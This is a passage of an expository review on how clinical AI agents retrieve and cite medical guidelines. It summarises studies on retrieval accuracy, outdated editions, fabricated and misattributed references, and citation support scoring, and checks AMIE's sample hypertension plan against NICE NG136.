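Retrieval has worked much better when the library contains only the guidelines the questions are about. Vach and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini 85 questions about the two German guidelines in their library. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist, who did not know which model had written each answer, judged 20.0% of its answers correct without retrieval and 57.6% with it. The share of wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%, and the rest were inaccurate but unlikely to lead to harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the four models that had retrieval, with 70.6% correct.

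One of the researchers then looked for the cause of each of the 50 wrong answers from those four models, and attributed 40 to retrieval, 8 to the model's reasoning and 2 to the wording of the question. In some cases the search had confused surgery to clear a narrowed carotid artery with a stent to hold it open. A document-level score would have missed this error because both treatments appear in the same guideline.

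In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models. They wrote 50 questions about Germany's oral cancer guideline, which is rated S3, the country's highest grade for guideline methodology. Five models answered the questions with and without passages from the guideline. The search combined keywords and embeddings, and its recall@5 was 92%.

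An automated judge scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing whether the answer had used retrieval. It also marked any answer that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or invented specific details. The team called this content-level hallucination and counted it whether or not the answer had a citation. They later tested accuracy on 25 more questions about the same guideline.

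| Model | Accuracy, without → with retrieval | Answers with hallucination, without → with | Accuracy gain on 25 further questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 → 4.34 | 36% → 4% | 1.24 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 → 4.38 | 64% → 4% | 1.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 → 4.34 | 58% → 6% | 1.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 → 4.44 | 26% → 2% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 → 4.48 | 28% → 4% | 0.64 |

Across the five models, hallucination fell from 42% to 4%. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on average, but most of the gain came from the three weaker models. The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant.

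Retrieval can improve accuracy even for strong models. On the further questions, DeepSeek gained as much as the weaker models, and GPT-5's gain was significant. DeepSeek had also started from a lower score on those questions, 3.68. Vollmer and colleagues note that a model close to the top of the scale has little room to improve, which could explain at least part of the pattern.

The team also gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline directly, without a search. Its accuracy rose to 4.96 and its hallucination rate fell to zero, so even a search with 92% recall had left room for improvement. The team also emphasised the share of citations that matched the retrieved text, which rose from 0% without retrieval to between 51% and 89% with it. The 0% was inevitable, since a model without retrieved text cannot cite a place in it.

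These tests are quite favorable to retrieval because the questions and reference answers both came from the guideline. They show what retrieval can add once someone has chosen the right guideline, but not whether an agent would have chosen it from a library of hundreds.

### The right guideline but the wrong part of it

A search that returns the right guideline gets full marks on a document-level score even if the relevant recommendation is never passed to the model. Lin and Du (2026) measured this gap in *From PDF to Evidence*. They wrote 199 questions about 26 guidelines in English and Chinese, linking each question to a page and to one element on it, such as a paragraph or a table. Their search put the right page among its first five results for 87.9% of the questions, but the right element for only 54.3%. So for about a third of the questions, it found the page but missed the linked element.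 Some of those misses may be harmless, since another element on the page could contain the same information.

Giving the model the entire document avoids this kind of miss but can make the model follow the guidance less closely. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared full BMJ documents with short structured extracts from them. Every Gemini model they tested followed the guidance more closely with the extract, even when the full document was certain to be the right one. They think the full document distracts the model with advice for other patient groups and stages of treatment. This is evidence against AMIE's use of whole documents, though perhaps weaker than it seems, because the team had generated the test cases from the same extracts, so the extracts were bound to fit them well.

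### Tables and flowcharts lost in conversion

Publishers usually issue guidelines as PDF files, and most retrieval systems convert these to plain text and cut the text into pieces. This damages tables most. A cut through a dosing table can separate "10 mg" from the column heading that identifies which patients should get it. The search may then return the right piece of the right guideline, but the model still can't determine which patients the dose is for. Unreadable tables were among the causes of the wrong answers that Vach and colleagues examined.

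Lin and Du dealt with this by storing each row of a table with its column headings. For questions that depended on a table, their search found the right element 74.7% of the time, compared with 50.6% when it searched each element's converted text alone. The same method did worse on questions about ordinary text, 43.6% against 53.5%, because it grouped several paragraphs together. The search found the right element for only 2 of the 15 questions that depended on a flowchart, partly because the team had converted the flowcharts of just one guideline into a searchable form.

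Other teams have tried to keep more of the original layout. In *A multi-query, multimodal, receiver-augmented solution to extract contemporary cardiology guideline information*, Radke, Diller and colleagues (2025) describe a system for European cardiology guidelines that never splits a table. They had a model describe each flowchart in words and checked the extracted images by hand.

*Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) describes a system that searches 7,001 images of pages from 305 files instead of converting them to text. This preserves every table, but the search has to find the right image. When Lin and Du tried ColPali, another system that searches page images, it put the right page among its first five results for only 49.7% of their questions.

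### Old editions and other countries' guidance

Two editions of a guideline usually have almost the same title and cover the same subject, so a search can return the wrong one. If the evaluator matches results by title or topic, the old edition counts as a hit. This can have serious consequences. For example, the 2017 and 2025 American blood pressure guidelines make recommendations of different strengths for the same kidney patients.

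Bergamaschi and colleagues tested this with 630 cases in which the recommended care had changed between December 2025 and September 2026. Without a guideline, the Gemini models followed the new advice in 70.9% of cases on average. Giving them the new edition raised this by 15.0 percentage points. Giving them the old edition lowered every model's score well below what it was without a guideline, so retrieving the old edition would have been worse than retrieving nothing.

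Searching more widely only partly solves the problem. In the same test, a web search raised adherence to the new advice by 4.6 points, less than a third of the gain from the new edition itself. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built 721 multiple-choice questions from differences between successive editions. Without retrieval, GPT-5 chose the answer from the old edition 15% of the time. Adding search tools changed results by −3.15% to +14.14%, so the tools made results worse in at least one comparison.

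Controlling what goes into the library is more reliable. Radke and colleagues included only the newest guideline on each topic and told the model to prefer newer advice where guidelines overlapped. That works for a plan written today, but it would not help a reviewer check whether a decision made in 2019 followed the guideline in force at the time.

Guidance from another country causes the same problem, and checking the publication date won't reveal it. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 pairs of cases, each with one American and one international case, on topics where BMJ's American and international editions disagree. Without any guideline, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the American cases. Giving them the correct edition raised the international score by 18.9 points to 77.0%, while the wrong edition sharply reduced scores for both groups. A reader might miss the mistake because,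 on international cases, some models mentioned the NHS and told patients to call 999, Britain's emergency number, while applying American criteria for diagnosis and treatment.

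## Whether the cited source exists and is the one described

Even when the search finds the right guideline, the model can still write the wrong title, year or identifier in the reference, or cite a document it never retrieved. Whether a cited source exists and matches its reference is the easiest thing to check about a citation, and researchers have checked this for tens of thousands of references.

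### How the check works

A reference normally has a description (title, authors, journal and year) and an identifier. The identifier may be a PubMed ID, the number given to each record in the US National Library of Medicine's index, or a DOI (digital object identifier), which the publisher registers. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) explains that many checkers prefer PubMed IDs because each number belongs to exactly one publication and a program can look it up in under ten seconds. Tracing a reference such as "Gilhus et al., 2016" by hand takes two to five minutes, because several papers may fit.

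The checker looks up the identifier and compares the record with the description. If they don't match, or the identifier leads nowhere, the checker searches for the title, since a real document may have the wrong identifier beside it. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for every title in PubMed and three broader indexes. Their program selected titles with a similarity score of at least 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a person then ruled out different papers with nearly the same title.

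Suppose an agent cites a blood pressure guideline. The possible results are:

| The identifier leads to | A title search finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The guideline, and every detail matches | not needed | Correct |
| The guideline, but the reference gives the wrong year | not needed | Wrong in detail |
| Nothing | The guideline | Wrong in detail |
| A paper on orthodontics | The guideline | Misattributed |
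| Nothing | Nothing | Fabricated |
| A paper on orthodontics | Nothing | Fabricated or misattributed, depending on the checker's rule |

The last row can distort comparisons between studies. Topaz and colleagues judge a reference by its title, so they count it as fabricated if the title is invented, whatever its identifier points to. A checker who looks only at the identifier would record the same reference as misattributed.

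Checkers can also mistake real sources for fabricated ones. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), an audit of agents that answer biomedical research questions, describes a first pass that overcounted fabrication more than tenfold. The program had sent the databases too many requests, and it recorded the resulting temporary refusals as missing documents. If a medical society publishes a guideline only on its own website, the catalogue may not list it, and a strict checker may call it fabricated although anyone can download it.

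### References from memory

Early studies found that AI models often invented references. In 2024, Chelli reported in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* that 28.6% of references from GPT-4 and 91.4% of those from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, were hallucinated.

Newer models still invent references when they cannot search. Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it from memory. In 55.4% of the 24,518 responses, the model named a paper that the team could not find in any index. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. The task may have been harder than ordinary citation, because the removed reference was fabricated in 50 of the passages, and there may be no real paper that fits some of them.

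Fabrication rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, partly because it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses. It fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give.

Models that named real papers about equally often differed widely in how well they described them:

| Model | Responses with a real paper and a working identifier | Authors correct, among those papers | Everything correct, among all responses |
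|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |

In the typical error, the model gave the right first author and made up the coauthors. A clinician can still open and read the cited source, so the share of references with any error overstates the practical problem. Human writers also make citation errors; according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, systematic reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles.

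Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, studied a narrower field, neurocritical care (intensive care for severe brain injury or illness). With search switched off, they asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 each for ten recent references on each of ten topics, and told them not to invent anything. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had written them, and agreed on the score for 95.3%.

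Seifi and Seyfi found some kind of error in 55.0% of the references and could not trace 28.3% to any publication. DeepSeek fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok 50%. The fabrication rate varied by topic, from 6.7% for blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage to 50.0% for monitoring the brain with several instruments at once. Seifi and Seyfi suggest that models do better on topics with large, well-known trials, but this explanation is tentative because there were only 30 references per topic.

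A missing identifier was a weak sign of fabrication. Of the 85 fabricated references, 46 had no identifier, 36 had a wrong or broken one, and 3 had one that resolved. Some genuine references also had no identifier.

### Citing a guideline from memory

These studies asked for journal references. Major guidelines are fewer and better known than research papers, so a model can easily name a real one, and the harder task is getting its contents right. In *Do They Really Know?*, Belligoli, Bitterman and Miller (2025) gave four models 50 invented breast cancer cases and asked for treatment recommendations and the exact guideline text supporting them.

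They used guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), which restricts access to its text, and from the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) and the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), which do not. No model reproduced a passage word for word. The share of cases in which a model's citation reflected the guideline's content was:

| Model | NCCN | ASCO | ESMO |
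|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 64% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26% | 28% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 68% | 84% |

GPT-4 did best on the restricted guideline, so much of its content must have reached the model, perhaps through articles that discuss it. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have memorized more. The study still exposes a weakness of existence checks for guidelines in particular, because a citation to "the NCCN breast cancer guideline" would pass even if the model had made up the text it attributed to that guideline.

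### References written with web search

Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, checked the bibliographic details of whatever references the model gave when asked questions based on guidelines. They turned 70 recommendations from four American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons guidelines into questions. The guidelines covered hip fractures in older adults, rotator cuff injuries, hip dysplasia in children, and cancer in the thigh bone. Five medical students each put all 70 questions to ChatGPT-5 and compared the references in its answers with PubMed.

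The 350 answers contained 2,736 references. The students classed 7.13% of them as fabricated and found 49.34% correct in all seven details they checked. The PubMed ID had errors most often, in 37.28% of references, compared with 7.24% for the year. Every reference was fully correct in only 28 answers (8%).

The fabrication rate is hard to interpret. ChatGPT could search the web, but nobody recorded when it did, so the rate may combine references generated with and without search. The students also counted any study missing from PubMed as fabricated, so some of those may be real. Only one student checked each reference.

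In a study posted on the medical preprint server medRxiv in August 2026, Shin, Lee and colleagues had three AI models write 270 reviews on cardiology topics with search enabled. They checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises the study.

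Misattribution accounted for 77% of the errors and fabrication for only 0.6%, according to Yesil Science. The 77% must be a share of the problem references, since no model had problems in more than 29.6% of its references. That means about 700 to 1,800 references were misattributed, depending on how many each model wrote. If the 0.6% is also a share of the problem references, about 6 to 14 were fabricated. Even if it is a share of all 8,050 references, only 48 were.

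Part of this gap may come from how citations are classified. In the summary, a citation is misattributed if its PubMed ID is valid but leads to an entirely different article. That could include citations with invented titles and working IDs, which Topaz and colleagues would call fabricated.

The summary also describes misattribution as citing real papers for claims they don't contain, which is a different fault from giving the wrong PubMed ID. If only the ID is wrong, the paper described may exist and support the sentence, and a title search will find it. A title search can't repair a fabricated reference, because there is no such paper to find.

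The summary also concludes that popular topics are just as prone to errors as niche ones, because the difference between topics was not statistically significant (P = 0.052). That conclusion is too strong for a result so close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

### An automatic verifier

Shin and colleagues also tested an automatic way to find bad references. It uses chain-of-verification, in which a language model breaks a check into several questions and answers them one at a time. They compared its results on 270 references with the judgments of experts, who had found 62 of the references problematic.

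The verifier caught 60 of the 62 problem references (96.8% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged about 3 of the 208 sound ones (98.6% specificity). An editor who checked only the flagged references would have had 63 to read instead of 270, and would have missed two problems.

The verifier caught every misattributed or fabricated reference, so the two references it missed had other errors. This is weak evidence that it can catch fabrication, because if fabricated references were as rare in the test set as in the reviews, there would have been at most two of them.

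The test did not measure whether the verifier can tell if a paper supports the sentence that cites it. All the references came from cardiology reviews, so the result may not apply to management plans, which may cite guidelines on an organisation's website that have no PubMed ID to look up.

### Why search helps, and why a working link can mislead

A model that knows a field well can often guess a plausible title or journal, but it cannot work out a PubMed ID, because the digits are unrelated to the paper's subject. PubMed assigns IDs in sequence and most in the range already used belong to some paper, so a wrong guess usually leads to a different, real paper. A model that has just read the record can copy the ID.

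Saqlain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, measured how often the PubMed IDs that AI models cite exist and how often they belong to relevant papers. Two small Gemini models judged 100 scientific claims and cited PubMed IDs for their verdicts, once from memory and once with a PubMed search tool. From memory, they cited 335 IDs, of which 327 existed. A language model from another developer judged only 3 of those 327 papers relevant to the claim. For example, one ID cited for a claim about proteins that regulate inflammation belonged to a paper called "The proper eyeglasses for children".

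When the models used search, the same judge rated 67% of the papers they cited as relevant, and the models almost never cited a paper that the search had not returned. The judge seems reliable enough to detect a difference this large. In a test on 50 papers, it accepted 21 of the 25 relevant ones and rejected all 25 irrelevant ones.

Other studies also find few invented sources when models search. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an earlier test in which four of five models invented many web addresses, but the fifth, which searched first, did not have this problem. In *OpenBioRQ*, three agents with biomedical search tools cited 4,863 identifiers, and only about 35, or 0.7%, did not exist. GLM-5.1 did much worse than the other two agents, mainly because it supplied clinical trial registration numbers from memory. Restricting a model to a list of allowed citations, as AMIE's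 decoding constraint does, prevents it from inventing identifiers.

A model that searches can still get citation details wrong, as the high rate of misattribution in the cardiology reviews shows. This is possibly because a web search may return a publisher's page or a news article without the PubMed ID, so the model fills it in from memory. Topaz and colleagues suggest that retrieval should supply the full record. The model would then only choose the document, and a program would print the title, authors, year and PubMed ID from the catalogue.

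This would prevent wrong details, but the model could still choose the wrong document. The reader would then have less warning than a dead link gives, because a working link looks like confirmation. *OpenBioRQ* argues that this makes a real but unsuitable reference more serious than an obvious fake, though it did not test how readers respond. In its audit, a language model judged that 15.9% of the real references did not support the claims they accompanied.

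A working link is also more likely to mislead when the wrong document resembles the right one. A doctor who opens a paper on children's eyeglasses will notice the mistake. But some of ChatGPT-5's wrong PubMed IDs led to another article in the same journal or volume, which a busy reader might accept. With guidelines, the closest wrong document is often the previous edition. If a plan describes the 2025 American blood pressure guideline but links to the 2017 one, a program that compares only titles and allows small differences could accept the link.

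## Whether the cited text supports the recommended action

After confirming that a cited guideline exists, an evaluator still has to read it to check whether it recommends the action in the plan. This takes much longer than looking up an identifier, and the scores depend on what the evaluator counts as support.

### Splitting the plan and judging each claim

The checker first splits the plan into claims small enough for a single verdict. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the example of the statement that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with two copies of a gene variant linked to iron overload have a related disease. They treat this as two claims, because a source could contain one figure and not the other.

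The checker then pairs each claim with the text cited for it. If the citations lead to whole guidelines, as AMIE's do, the checker must first find the passage closest to the claim. A claim can look unsupported because the checker missed the right page.

Most evaluators use textual entailment to decide whether the cited text supports the recommended action. A text entails a claim if a reader who accepts the text as true would conclude from it that the claim is true. It doesn't matter whether the reader already believes the claim for another reason.

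The reader may still need medical knowledge to see that the cited text supports a claim. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) mentions the claim that cardiac injury is common in critical cases of COVID-19. A paper cited for this claim might report only raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A judge who doesn't know what troponin indicates would wrongly reject the paper as support.

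Most cases fit one of four verdicts: full support if the cited text establishes every point of the claim, partial support if it establishes only some, no support if it establishes none, and contradiction if it conflicts with the claim. For example, NICE's hypertension guideline would contradict a plan to combine an ACE inhibitor with an ARB.

Some evaluators use a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a fairly small model that labels each pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The "neutral" label covers both a passage that supports half the claim and a passage on another subject. A larger language model can follow instructions to label these cases separately.

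*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) combines NLI with a knowledge graph, a database that stores biomedical facts as links between things such as drugs and diseases. This may catch more false claims, but it mixes support with correctness, since a claim can agree with the graph even if the cited passage never mentions it.

### A plan scored by hand

Suppose that a 58-year-old man's blood pressure is still high on full doses of three drugs, and his potassium is 4.2 mmol/l. An agent writes him a plan with five claims. It cites three recommendations from NICE's hypertension guideline, NG136:

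- Recommendation A is to confirm the raised readings with a portable or home monitor before considering further treatment.
- Recommendation B is to consider low-dose spironolactone, a diuretic, if potassium is 4.5 or less.
- Recommendation C is to check sodium, potassium and kidney function within a month of starting the drug, and to repeat the tests as needed.

| Claim in the plan | Cited | Verdict |
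|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the raised readings at home first | A | Full support |
| 2. Start spironolactone at 25 mg a day | B | Partial support |
| 3. Check sodium, potassium and kidney function within a month | B, C | None from B, full support from C |
| 4. Stop the drug if potassium rises above 6.0 | C | No support |
| 5. See him again in three months | none | No citation |

Recommendation B names the drug in claim 2 and calls for a low dose, but it doesn't specify 25 mg, and its "consider" is weaker than the claim's "start". Claim 4 may be sensible, but recommendation C sets no limit for stopping the drug.

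Evaluators usually summarise such verdicts with two measures. They share their names with the retrieval measures but count different things:

Citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims

Citation precision = citations that contribute support ÷ all citations

Only claims 1 and 3 have full support, so recall is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The plan cites a source five times, and three of these citations at least partly support their claims (A for claim 1, B for claim 2 and C for claim 3), so precision is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Citation coverage, which is what a doctor glancing at the plan would see, is 80%, because four of the five claims have a citation.

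### How the definitions change the score

These formulas follow Wang and colleagues, who require full support for recall but accept partial support for precision. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) uses similar definitions: the share of sentences that their cited passages entail, and the share of citations that help. Other reasonable choices would give the same plan different scores:

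| Scoring rule | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Full support for recall, full or partial for precision | 40% | 60% |
| Full or partial support for both | 60% | 60% |
| Full support for both | 40% | 40% |
| First rule, leaving out the claim with no citation | 50% | 60% |

Partial support is common enough for this choice to matter. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on medical fact-checking in which the evidence only partly supported 62.4% of claims. Partial support is also harder to judge. In their own study, experts agreed well on whether the citations together fully supported a statement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but less well on whether a single citation helped (0.66).

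The methods also differ in whether the judge reads the cited passages together or one at a time. Suppose claim 2 had been "Spironolactone is an option for him because his blood pressure is high on three drugs". One passage in NG136 defines this as resistant hypertension, and recommendation B includes spironolactone as a treatment for it. Only the two passages together support the claim. Wang and colleagues join the passages, so they would count the claim as supported. Wu and colleagues check each source separately, so they could count it as unsupported if the passages came from different documents.

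The choice of definition can change published scores a lot. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scores the same answers under two definitions. The precision of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, was 39.5% under a widely used scheme called ALCE and 72.3% under the paper's own scheme, while recall hardly changed (23.7% and 26.1%).

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), which introduced ALCE, reports that ALCE's NLI classifier can't detect partial support. In a comparison with human judgments, about a third of the citations the classifier had marked as irrelevant were useful.

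An evaluator also needs to report both measures, because a system can do well on one and badly on the other. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), human raters found that 89.5% of Bing Chat's citations supported the statements they accompanied, but only 58.7% of its statements were fully supported.

### Two of AMIE's citations, checked against NG136

The same procedure works on AMIE's sample plan for Gurmeet, a fictional patient with a suspected pheochromocytoma. Six actions in the plan cite NG136. Two of them are useful to check because one orders a specific test and the other gives the patient advice. The advice contains two claims.

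| Claim in the plan | Closest text in the current NG136 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Order metanephrines in blood and urine | Consider the need for specialist investigations if signs and symptoms suggest a secondary cause | Partial support |
| Teach him the importance of checking his blood pressure regularly at home | Offer home monitoring to confirm a diagnosis if a portable monitor is unsuitable; train people who choose to monitor themselves | Partial support |
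| Tell him to seek immediate help for severe headaches, palpitations or heavy sweating | Refer suspected pheochromocytoma for specialist assessment on the same day | Partial support at most |

NG136 does not mention metanephrines. It does support looking further, because a pheochromocytoma is a secondary cause, meaning another disease that raises blood pressure. But a doctor with only NG136 would not learn which test to order, and the guideline's "consider the need for" is much weaker than the plan's "order". The plan also cites a BMJ document for this action. If that document names the tests, the two citations together may fully support the claim, but the NG136 citation would still add little.

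The advice on home monitoring matches its source more closely. NICE recommends that people who choose to monitor their own blood pressure be trained and told what to do if they miss their target, but it doesn't recommend regular home monitoring for everyone with high blood pressure.

The third claim shares several words with its source but concerns a different decision. NICE lists headache, palpitations and sweating among the signs that should make a doctor suspect the tumour and refer the patient the same day. Gurmeet already has headaches and sweating, but the plan lists the three signs, in more severe form, as reasons to seek help later.

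In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, the plan for Gurmeet schedules follow-up in one to two weeks and a referral only if the tests confirm the tumour. NICE recommends same-day specialist assessment when a doctor only suspects one, so the plan's timing conflicts with a guideline it cites six times.

A later change to the guideline cannot explain the conflict. In its *Update information*, NICE dates the recommendations on same-day referral to August 2019, years before Palepu and colleagues built AMIE. The only new recommendation NICE lists from its February 2026 review concerns healthy living. AMIE gives the model each retrieved document in full, so the referral recommendation was almost certainly in the model's input.

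Checking each action against its own citations would not have revealed the conflict, because the referral cites only a BMJ document and the follow-up appointment cites nothing. A checker would have to compare each action with every guideline the plan uses, including those cited only for other actions.

It is less clear whether the slower timing is a clinical error. The British and Irish Hypertension Society's *BIHS criteria for referral to a hypertension specialist* (2023) lists suspected pheochromocytoma under routine referral, although the society also expects doctors to have followed NG136 first. British guidance is therefore not unanimous about the urgency, but both bodies advise referral on suspicion, and the plan waits for confirmation. BMJ's document may recommend testing first, in which case the plan follows one of its sources and departs from another with no note to the reader.

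### SourceCheckup's results for older models

Wu and colleagues automated this kind of check in a pipeline called SourceCheckup, published as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature Communications* in 2025. The figures below come from the preprint and are for models from early 2024 or before, which are now well out of date.

The team downloaded 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's website for patients, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and r/AskDocs (a Reddit forum for medical questions). GPT-4 wrote one question from each page, for a total of 1,200. Five models answered the questions briefly and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and compared each statement with every source in the same answer. An answer with three statements and two sources needed six verdicts, and the whole evaluation needed more than 40,000.

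A statement counted as supported if at least one source in the response supported it, and a response counted as fully supported if all its statements were supported.

| Model | Working web addresses | Supported statements | Fully supported responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
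| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Even with web search, about three in ten statements had no support. This does not seem to be an error by the judge, since doctors agreed with 105 of the 110 rejections they reviewed for GPT-4 with search.

Some of those failures were missing citations rather than bad ones, because GPT-4 with search gave no sources in over 20% of its responses, even though the prompt required them. If all those responses counted as failures, more than two-thirds of the responses with sources were fully supported. Unsupported statements were also concentrated in some responses. If they had been spread evenly, only around one response in ten would have been fully supported, since this model's responses averaged about six statements each.

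The cited sources fully supported nearly 80% of the responses GPT-4 with search gave to the Mayo Clinic questions, but only about 30% of its responses to the Reddit questions. Wu and colleagues explain that one page can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while a Reddit question is more open-ended and may need sources from several fields. A management plan for a patient with several conditions is probably more like the Reddit questions.

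Because models presented their sources in different ways, the team did not match each statement to a particular source. They counted a statement as supported if any source in the answer supported it. A doctor who followed the citation beside a particular action might therefore find support less often than these figures suggest. The measures also did not penalize irrelevant sources. When GPT-4 worked without search, 43.6% of its working links supported nothing in the answer, compared with 4.1% when it searched.

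### Better citations without better answers

Wang and colleagues built MedCite to raise these rates. It first searches PubMed and writes an answer that cites the results. It then searches again for each statement in the answer, uses a language model to select abstracts to cite from the new results, and merges the two sets of citations.

One of their two test sets was BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions with expert answers and a list of abstracts that support them. With GPT-4o, the methods compared as follows on its yes/no questions:

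| Method | Correct answers | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search once, then write with citations | 92.6% | 53.9% | 57.3% |
| Write without searching, then find citations | 87.7% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| MedCite | 92.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

The second method produced worse answers than the first but much better citations. This can happen because a citation gets a perfect score if a tool finds an abstract that agrees with what the model has already written, even when the statement is false or irrelevant. In another of the team's tests, letting a small Llama model search before it wrote raised its accuracy from 71.4% to 82.9% while citation recall fell from 59.1% to 49.0%, so a developer who looked only at citation scores would have chosen the less accurate version.

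MedCite also gives an example of a citation that matches the topic but not the claim. The claim was that chlorotoxin is a type of peptide (a short chain of amino acids), but an embedding search returned a document about calitoxin, a different toxin, which did not support it. With a Llama model, citation recall was 65.9% for embedding search alone, 77.5% for keyword search, and 77.8% when keywords were used to find candidates and embeddings to rank them. Drug names could cause the same problem in a plan, since a passage on enalapril will look much like one on lisinopril.

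Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) reported far lower support in *VERICITE*. They gave four models 500 BioASQ questions, each with three or five PubMed abstracts, and asked for answers with citations in the text. A natural language inference (NLI) classifier classified only 27% to 41% of the citations as supporting their sentences. The rate fell further when the models received more abstracts, up to 15.

Better retrieval did not substantially improve the citations. When Ma and colleagues gave the models the abstracts listed in BioASQ itself, the answers improved, but the models still attached suitable evidence to the wrong sentences or wrote sentences that went beyond it.

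The gap between VERICITE's 27–41% and MedCite's 83.9% is smaller than it looks. The models in VERICITE searched once and cited as they wrote, like the first method in the table above, which had a precision of 57.3% with GPT-4o and 38.7% with the small Llama model. MedCite also gave credit for partial support, which an NLI classifier may well label neutral. The remaining difference could easily come from the choice of judge.

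### Searching for evidence against a claim

A citation can fully support a claim that other good evidence contradicts. A checker who reads only the cited text will miss that other evidence, and so will the reader. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, by Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, describes a competition that tested whether systems could find such evidence. TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, is a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

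In one task, teams received 194 sentences from answers to 40 medical questions, with abstracts already known to support them. For each sentence, a system had to find up to three more supporting abstracts and up to three contradicting ones in a collection of nearly 27 million. The organisers considered the contradicting abstracts more important and wanted them listed first.

Experts then read 244 abstracts for ten of the questions and labelled each one as supporting, partially supporting, contradicting, neutral or irrelevant. For requests for support, strict scoring accepted only supporting abstracts, while relaxed scoring also accepted partially supporting ones. Under relaxed scoring, the best systems reached 68.3% precision for supporting abstracts.

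The systems did very badly at finding contradicting abstracts. The highest scores were a precision of 8.3% and a recall of 10%, both from the organisers' own simple baseline, which used an NLI classifier. The scores may be low partly because many of the sentences had no contradicting abstract among those the experts read. By the published formula, a system scores zero for such a sentence whatever it returns. Still, a doctor should not take the absence of contradicting citations as a sign that the system looked for them and found none.

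In the other task, systems wrote answers of up to 250 words to 30 questions from members of the public, with up to three citations per sentence. Experts finished assessing 17 sets of answers. The share of sentences with at least one supporting citation ranged from 31% to 88%. Gupta and colleagues call this "citation coverage", but it is closer to citation recall, because only supporting citations count.

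The share of citations that supported their sentences ranged from 23% to 92%. The system with the highest share used a small Llama model and left about a quarter of its sentences without a supporting citation. The same team's larger model left 12% of its sentences without one, but 21% of its citations did not support their sentences. Between 1.1% and 6.5% of citations contradicted their sentences, and these are worse than missing citations because readers can mistake them for support.

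These figures come from the experts. An automated judge gave some systems much higher scores. For one system based on GPT-5, it rated 94.5% of citations as supporting, while the experts rated 70.0% as supporting.

The organisers also measured how many of the required points the answers covered. One system's answers covered 29%, but only 8% excluding unsupported sentences. The stricter measure could be useful for management plans. It would count how many of the necessary actions a plan includes with a supporting citation, so an agent could not raise its score by leaving out actions that are hard to cite.

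### Why actions are harder to support than facts

The sentences in BioASQ and BioGen are mostly statements of fact. A recommended action contains details that a statement of fact often lacks, and any of these details can go beyond what the source supports, even when the source covers the same topic. The 25 mg spironolactone dose in the hand-scored plan is one example, but other errors can be harder to see.

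Suppose a plan sets a 50-year-old woman's target for home blood pressure readings at below 140/90 and cites NICE guideline NG136. The guideline does include that target for people her age, but for readings taken in a clinic. Its target for home readings is below 135/85. The plan therefore contradicts the guideline it cites, even though it matches the passage about the clinic target almost word for word.

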